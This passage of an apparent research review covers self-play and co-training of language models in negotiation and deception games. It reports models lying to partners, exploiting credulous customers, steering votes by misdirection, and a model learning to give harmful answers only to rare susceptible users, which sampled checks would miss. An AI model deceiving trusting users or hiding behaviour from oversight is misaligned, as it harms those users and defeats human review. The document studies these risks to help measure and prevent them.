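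Training all the crewmates at once caused another problem. They sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the imposter spoke, and to vote against whoever spoke. This was a private convention, like the collusion in telesales. It won nearly every game in the first iteration, but would fail if the imposter knew about it or a team-mate didn't. The researchers prevented it by always keeping one crewmate's weights frozen.

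### One model playing itself

Two projects from 2025 used plain self-play, with one set of weights in both roles, to improve reasoning rather than honesty. Their results are still relevant to how self-play affects a language model.

Earlier projects had avoided reinforcement learning with several agents at this scale, which takes a lot of compute and is unstable. In 2024, for instance, Liao, Tomlin and Klein studied self-play in games that are not zero-sum, but trained their models to imitate saved conversations. They measured the models' scores, not exploitability or honesty. That same year, Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier for people to check by using prover-verifier games, in which a model writes solutions and a verifier learns to tell good ones from deliberately misleading ones. Easier checking helps a listener catch errors, but it does not measure exploitability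 or the speaker's honesty.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a form of poker with only three cards. They compared self-play with training against a frozen Gemini model:

| Training step | Self-play model's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier | Other model's win rate against frozen Gemini |
|---|---|---|
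| 16 | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

The steady 50–52% is not good evidence of continued learning, and the rise to 62.5% is not good evidence of exploitation, although Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret them that way. A model will win about half its games against a slightly older copy of itself if it is improving slowly, has stopped improving, or is cycling through the same strategies. A model that is simply learning to play will also win more often against any fixed opponent. Results outside the training games are more informative. Self-play on all three games raised one model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while training against frozen opponents helped less.

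*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison, using the cooperative card game Hanabi instead of negotiation. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored 88.0 at that game when moving first, compared with 75.3 for a model trained by self-play. But at Connect Four, a related game that neither model had trained on, the expert-trained model scored 20.4 and the self-play model 30.7. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored exactly zero at every other game. These uniform zeros suggest that it may have stopped producing valid moves, which would be a loss of general ability rather than a problem of strategy.

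Like Wang, Cai and colleagues, both projects found that the algorithm should normally compare each role's scores only with that role's own average. Without this, the reasoning that the *SPIRAL* models wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

Neither project measured exploitability or honesty. Yuan and colleagues tested their poker models against equilibrium opponents, but that doesn't measure exploitability, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adjust its play to exploit mistakes.

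### Penalising exploitability directly

If self-play doesn't reliably make a model hard to exploit, a developer could put exploitability into the reward. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, propose the score

u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx,

where u is the agent's payoff, e measures how exploitable it is, c measures harmful collusion and x measures costs to outsiders. The λs set the strength of each penalty. They call the method SEPO and tested it in May 2026 on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in five games, including auctions, negotiation and Kuhn poker.

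Here e is the average advantage that a short list of fixed, hand-written strategies gets over the agent. This is narrower than exploitability in the usual sense, which depends on the best possible opponent. The partners don't learn, so this is not co-training. The agents also choose from a fixed set of moves, so the experiment doesn't test honesty.

In Kuhn poker, e fell to zero for both models. Gemma reached zero by imitating expert play, before SEPO began. Qwen started at 0.705, reached zero after 75 steps and then rose to 0.847 by the end of training, which made it more exploitable than when it started. Arumugam and colleagues advise developers to monitor exploitability throughout training instead of simply keeping the last version.

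It is unclear how much the penalty contributed. GRPO updates the model according to how far each attempt's score is from the group's average, so subtracting the same penalty from every attempt has no effect. If two attempts score 1 and 0, they are 0.5 above and 0.5 below average, and subtracting 0.3 from both doesn't change that. Arumugam and colleagues point this out, and state that they avoid it by calculating the penalty separately for each attempt. But the algorithm they print calculates a single penalty for each training opponent and subtracts it from every attempt against that opponent, so it would cancel. If their code follows the printed version, the payoff alone produced the improvements. Their main results compare SEPO with an untrained model and with imitation, but not with a model trained on payoff alone, so they don't show how much the penalty added.

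In one negotiation game, imitating mostly cooperative negotiators raised Gemma's e from 0.06 to 6.03, because the model began conceding to anyone who pushed. SEPO training then lowered e to 0.14. Learning from well-behaved examples can therefore make a model much easier to exploit if those examples never include a hostile partner.

### Speakers and listeners trained separately

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained both of the skills that co-training would set against each other, but they trained one side at a time, against opponents that did not learn.

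Listeners improved when their training included the correct answers. In Avalon, a game of hidden teams, one Qwen model's accuracy at working out who was on which team rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify hidden wolves, training improved models' judgments most in the later stages of the game, when there was more evidence.

Speakers also improved, including at misdirection. In one experiment the model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. Its reward depended on getting the other players to vote for an innocent player of its choice. All five models tested improved at this. DeepSeek-7B improved the most, with its success at steering votes to its target rising by 28.7% and its team's win rate by 48.0%. The other players were existing models with frozen weights, so they couldn't learn to distrust the Minion. The metrics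 count votes and correct guesses about roles, not false statements. Nobody trained an opponent to exploit the finished models.

As in *Among Us*, rewarding only the final result worked poorly in Werewolf, because a win depends on many messages and on other players' mistakes. Average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at 0.38. In both studies, reliable progress came from rewards based on hidden facts stored in the game's software, such as who the imposter was. A developer training a customer to detect a seller's lies would similarly need to know which of the seller's claims were false.

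When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole villagers' side with such rewards, it won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine models playing the wolves. That is good evidence that its skills transfer to unfamiliar opponents, but none of the nine had trained to beat it. The researchers acknowledge that if opposing sides learned at the same time, they could escalate or cycle, which the experiments could not capture.

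### Which experiments measured exploitability or honesty

| Study | Who learned | Exploitability | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | Both sides, as separate models | Not measured | Measured in telesales only |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Both sides, in turn | Estimated with newly trained opponents | Described but not counted |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | One model in both roles | Not measured | Not measured |
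| Yuan and colleagues | One model in both roles | Not measured | Not measured |
| Arumugam and colleagues | One side | Measured only against fixed strategies | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | One side at a time | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these studies compared a speaker that was free to lie with the same speaker restricted to the truth, so the gain from being free to lie to a co-trained language model is still unknown.

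## Credulous partners in the training pool and after training

A seller that trains with sceptical buyers will later meet customers who had no part in its training, and some of them will believe what it tells them. The seller may have learned a fixed policy, its side of the equilibrium, which it follows with every partner. Or it may have learned to work out what kind of partner it has and to lie more to those who believe it.

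In the used-car game with a penalty of 0.3 for each lie, the equilibrium seller calls half the bad cars "good". These are the average payoffs per round when the customer is credulous and buys every car described as good:

| Seller | Bad cars called "good" | Seller's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plays its equilibrium part | 50% | 0.675 | 0 |
| Detects credulity and exploits it | 100% | 0.85 | −0.50 |

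The equilibrium seller gained nothing by lying to its training partner, but it gains 0.175 a round by lying to this customer, who loses the whole benefit of honest trade. So a credulous customer can be worse off even with a seller that doesn't try to detect credulity. A seller that recognises credulity gains twice as much, and the customer would have done better not to trade.

### A pool with some credulous buyers

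The training pool can also include credulous partners. Suppose a share k of the buyers in the pool are credulous and never change, while the rest are wary and learn. The seller can't tell the two kinds apart.

A sale is worth 1 and a lie costs 0.3, so lying pays only if more than 30% of the buyers who hear "good" go on to buy. If wary buyers do so with probability w, the overall share is k + (1 − k)w. When k is below 0.3, this share is 0.3 at equilibrium, just as it was without credulous buyers. Therefore

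w = (0.3 − k)/(1 − k).

The wary buyers make up for the credulous ones by buying less often. They lose nothing by this, because the seller still lies about half the bad cars, so buying still breaks even. The credulous buyers also break even, and lying still gains the seller nothing.

Once k passes 0.3, the wary buyers have stopped buying and can't cut back any further. The seller then calls every bad car "good" and earns k − 0.3 from each lie.

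| Credulous share (k) | Wary buyers who buy after "good" | Bad cars called "good" | Average gain from a lie | Credulous buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Lying is profitable when the share of credulous buyers exceeds the penalty divided by the value of a sale. Without a penalty this threshold is zero, so one credulous buyer in a thousand is enough.

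This protection works only if the wary buyers can learn. If every partner in the pool is frozen, like the three customers in the telesales experiment, none of them can respond to the seller's lies by buying less.

It also depends on the seller not being able to tell buyers apart. If it could identify the credulous ones perfectly, it would lie to them about every bad car and earn 0.7 each time, however rare they were. A rough clue can be enough. Suppose a tenth of buyers are credulous, and 90% of them ask a naive question that only 20% of wary buyers ask. Out of 1,000 buyers, 90 credulous and 180 wary ones ask it, so a third of those asking are credulous. That is above the threshold, so the seller can profitably lie to this group about every bad car, even if the wary buyers in it know this and stop buying.

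Language models can learn from clues of this kind. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users in therapy-style chats. Only 2% of the users would reward harmful answers, but the model learned to recognise these users from their earlier messages and behaved normally with almost everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading when such users were even rarer. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the harmful behaviour.

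### Accidental protection

Crawford's 2003 model of an attacker who announces a target also has a case where rational players protect the credulous and a case where they exploit them. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, illustrates the model with a stylised version of D-Day. The Allies announce a landing site and then choose Calais or Normandy, while the Germans choose which to defend. Landing at an undefended Calais is worth 2 to the Allies, and an undefended Normandy is worth 1. Some players on each side again follow simple rules, while the rest are fully rational.

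When rational players are common on both sides, their choices offset the mistakes of the rule-followers and "inadvertently protect them from exploitation". When rational players are rare, which Crawford considers more likely in practice, rational attackers choose the message that fools the most common type of defender.

Rational defenders can lose too in that case. The rule-following attackers all attack Calais, the more valuable target, and differ only in what they say beforehand. A rational defender who is probably facing one of them should therefore defend Calais, which leaves Normandy open to a rational attacker. Wary car buyers never lose this way, because they can always pass and get 0.

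In some games wary partners give the credulous no protection at all. In one version of the model by Kartik and colleagues, an analyst knows the true value x of a stock and wants investors to respond, on average, as if it were x + b. A share k of investors take the analyst's report m at face value. The rest see through it and act on x. The analyst gets exactly the average response it wants when

km + (1 − k)x = x + b, which gives m = x + b/k.

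If reports have no upper limit and b = 0.1, the analyst exaggerates by 0.2 when half the investors are credulous and by 1 when only a tenth are. So the rarer credulous investors are, the more each one is misled. The wary investors already respond correctly, so they have no reason to change their behavior in a way that would make exaggeration less rewarding. Kartik and colleagues suggest that this could justify forcing banks to separate their research from their investment banking, which would protect credulous investors without affecting the others.

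Credulous receivers can make communication more informative. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that when some receivers in a cheap-talk game are credulous, senders exaggerate and the resulting action is biased, but the messages convey more precise information than when everyone is strategic.

### What a mixed pool teaches

A training pool that includes early checkpoints that are still credulous can keep rewarding lies after the latest partners have become sceptical. In the telesales experiment, about 22% of the conversations that trained the seller were with an older version of the customer. If every older version had been credulous, that share would make lying profitable in the used-car game with a penalty of 0.2, but not with a penalty of 0.3.

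A league that keeps only its strongest members should gradually remove the credulous ones. The agent would then have less to gain from exploiting weakness and less reason to learn to detect it. But some developers want an agent that exploits weak opponents.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent to do this in May 2026. It learned by PPO against three groups of opponents:

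- a league of its highest-rated past versions
- a changing collection of other past versions
- a set of deliberately weak players, including one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds

The agent also has a memory. One part of its network reads the cards and bets from earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can recognise an opponent's habits and adjust. In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting, the researchers measured its winnings in big blinds, the standard betting unit:

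| Agent | Weak players used in training | Weak players it had not met |
|---|---|---|
| With memory of earlier hands | 1.10 a hand | 1.16 a hand |
| Same agent with that memory hidden | 0.54 a hand | 0.52 a hand |

About half the agent's winnings therefore came from recognising the opponent. An agent trained only in a league, without this kind of memory, won about 0.5 a hand from the familiar weak players. In Kuhn poker, hiding the memory cut winnings from 0.38 to 0.09.

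The agent also played nearly as well against an equilibrium opponent as an equilibrium player would. A developer who tested the agent only against strong opponents would therefore see something close to an equilibrium player and would not learn how it treats weak ones.

These results come from two tiny games, and nearly all the weak players in the tests followed a fixed rule, so they could neither learn nor set a trap. The agent could also win chips from someone who folds too often without making a false statement. Hiding the agent's memory is an imperfect test, because nothing in training made the agent play at equilibrium without that memory. Still, the results are good evidence that one policy can be both hard to exploit and very good at exploiting others.

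Weak partners can have the opposite effect in a game where both sides gain from cooperating. At Google, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Half of an agent's games were against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed policy. Nobody told the agent which kind it was facing, so it had to work this out from the other player's moves.

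Agents trained in this way ended up cooperating. Those trained only against other learners ended up defecting, and so did those told at the start whom they were facing. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to work out its partner's policy and adapt to it within a single game.
2. Adapting makes the agent vulnerable. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
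3. When two agents with this skill meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens the habit.

So removing every weak partner from the pool could remove the reward for exploitation but also some of the cooperation, much as scepticism stopped the sale of good cars in the basic used-car game. But the agents couldn't send messages, so the experiment can't show whether the same pressure would make them honest.

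### How credulous recent models are

The danger from a seller that exploits credulity depends on how often it meets credulous partners. *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026) measured this by having five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In some negotiations, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2 then used the transcripts to rate the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

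Credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, depending on the model and its role, while honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The typical informed model misled its partner without lying outright, and the partner was slightly too trusting. Credulity was lower, between 1.44 and 2.05, when neither side knew the other's limit.

But the trusting side usually got the better deal. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade. The researchers think the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side gave way. A high credulity score therefore doesn't show that a model loses money by believing its partner.

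This changed when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a seller against a frozen buyer, rewarding it only for its profit. With one of the two algorithms they tried, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on the typical deal. The seller's honesty fell by up to 0.72 points.

They also tried self-play, using one set of weights for both roles and rewarding each side for its own profit. The buyer's credulity rose by about 0.15 points when neither side knew the other's limit, and the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43 points, depending on the algorithm. The argument for co-training implies that the buyer should have become harder to fool. The two sides also closed fewer deals, which reduced their combined gains by up to 14% of what was available.

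This is evidence, though not decisive, against the premise that partners trained on their own rewards correct their errors (premise 3). The rise in credulity was small, and the experiment used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The trained model's messages stayed bland, and most of the change was in its price offers. Since messages made little difference to the price, the buyer may have had little to gain from learning to doubt them.

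*When Agents Lie*, from July 2026, found a much more costly kind of trust in groups that mixed different models. In its version of the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each announces whether it will order a cheap or an expensive meal and then orders privately. Everyone gets 3 if all order cheaply and 2 if nobody does, but an individual always does better by ordering the expensive meal. These are the average payoffs when one Llama 4 Maverick agent joined four agents of another type:

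| The other four agents | Llama, announcing first | The others, when Llama announces first | Llama, announcing last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 |

Llama tended to order cheaply when the other agents said they would, but the others ordered the expensive meal anyway. Llama did worse when it heard all the announcements before making its own, presumably because it had more false promises to act on. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, even though each agent saw what everyone had ordered and rated how much it trusted them.

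The others didn't need to recognise Llama's trust to profit from it. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, they also ordered the expensive meal every time, and each earned 2. They played the same way with trusting and wary partners, but only the trusting partner lost by it. In their mixed groups, about 90% of the announcements were false in the first round and none were false by the fourth, so these models stopped lying once it gained them nothing.

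Llama wasn't credulous in general, and it was often unreliable itself. In all-Llama groups, 98.4% of orders differed from what the agent had announced, mostly because agents announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one. The gaps between models were also much smaller in the other five games, at most about 0.45. All these models now have successors, which may be more or less trusting.

### Would a co-trained model try to deceive?

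One view is that a deployed model will not try to fool a credulous customer if fooling people never earned it a reward in training. The Qwen negotiators that never learned to exploit GPT-4.1 are some evidence for this. Training reinforces what a model does, so a trick that it never tries, or that never works, should not become a habit.

Models may already be in the habit of lying when self-play begins. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had existing models negotiate cases from a business-school course, with no further training. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32%, while some of xAI's models were below 10%. These models had learned from a great deal of human text and from earlier training that their developers have not fully described, so outsiders can't tell whether deception was ever rewarded. A model may also keep lying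 if it learned to do so early in co-training, when its partners were still gullible.

The opposing view is that a model that understands its partners well can discover that one is credulous within a single conversation, without updating its weights. The experiments by Murgoci and colleagues and by Weis and colleagues show that training on varied partners can produce this ability in small networks. For language models, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that existing reasoning models can infer a partner's strategy during repeated play and eventually respond to it as well as possible. Its result concerns games that go on indefinitely, so a ten-minute sales call might be too short for it to apply.

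*SAGE* (2026) gives examples of a language-model agent doing something similar in Goofspiel, a game in which players bid numbered cards for prizes. In one case, the equilibrium strategy bid 1 with probability 91%. The agent was almost certain that its opponent always bid the value of the prize, which was 1, so it bid 2 and won. The examples show that the agent can leave equilibrium play when it spots a weakness, but not how often it does so or whether it would use false statements to exploit one.

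In *When Agents Lie*, GPT-5.2 became more deceptive as it played a game in which at least one agent must give up part of its payoff or everyone loses. It went against 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 30% by the fifth. The researchers think it learned to rely on the others once they had shown that they would make the sacrifice. But this happened in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game in which all five agents were the same model. In several others, lying became much less common.

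The evidence for adaptation is therefore strong in small games and weaker in conversation. Developers could test for it by adapting the memory test from poker. They would give a co-trained seller a new, plainly credulous customer and compare how often the seller makes false claims when it can and can't see the earlier conversation. If the rate is higher when the seller can see how trusting the customer has been, it is detecting credulity and exploiting it. If the rate is the same, the seller is following a fixed policy, though it may still be lying.
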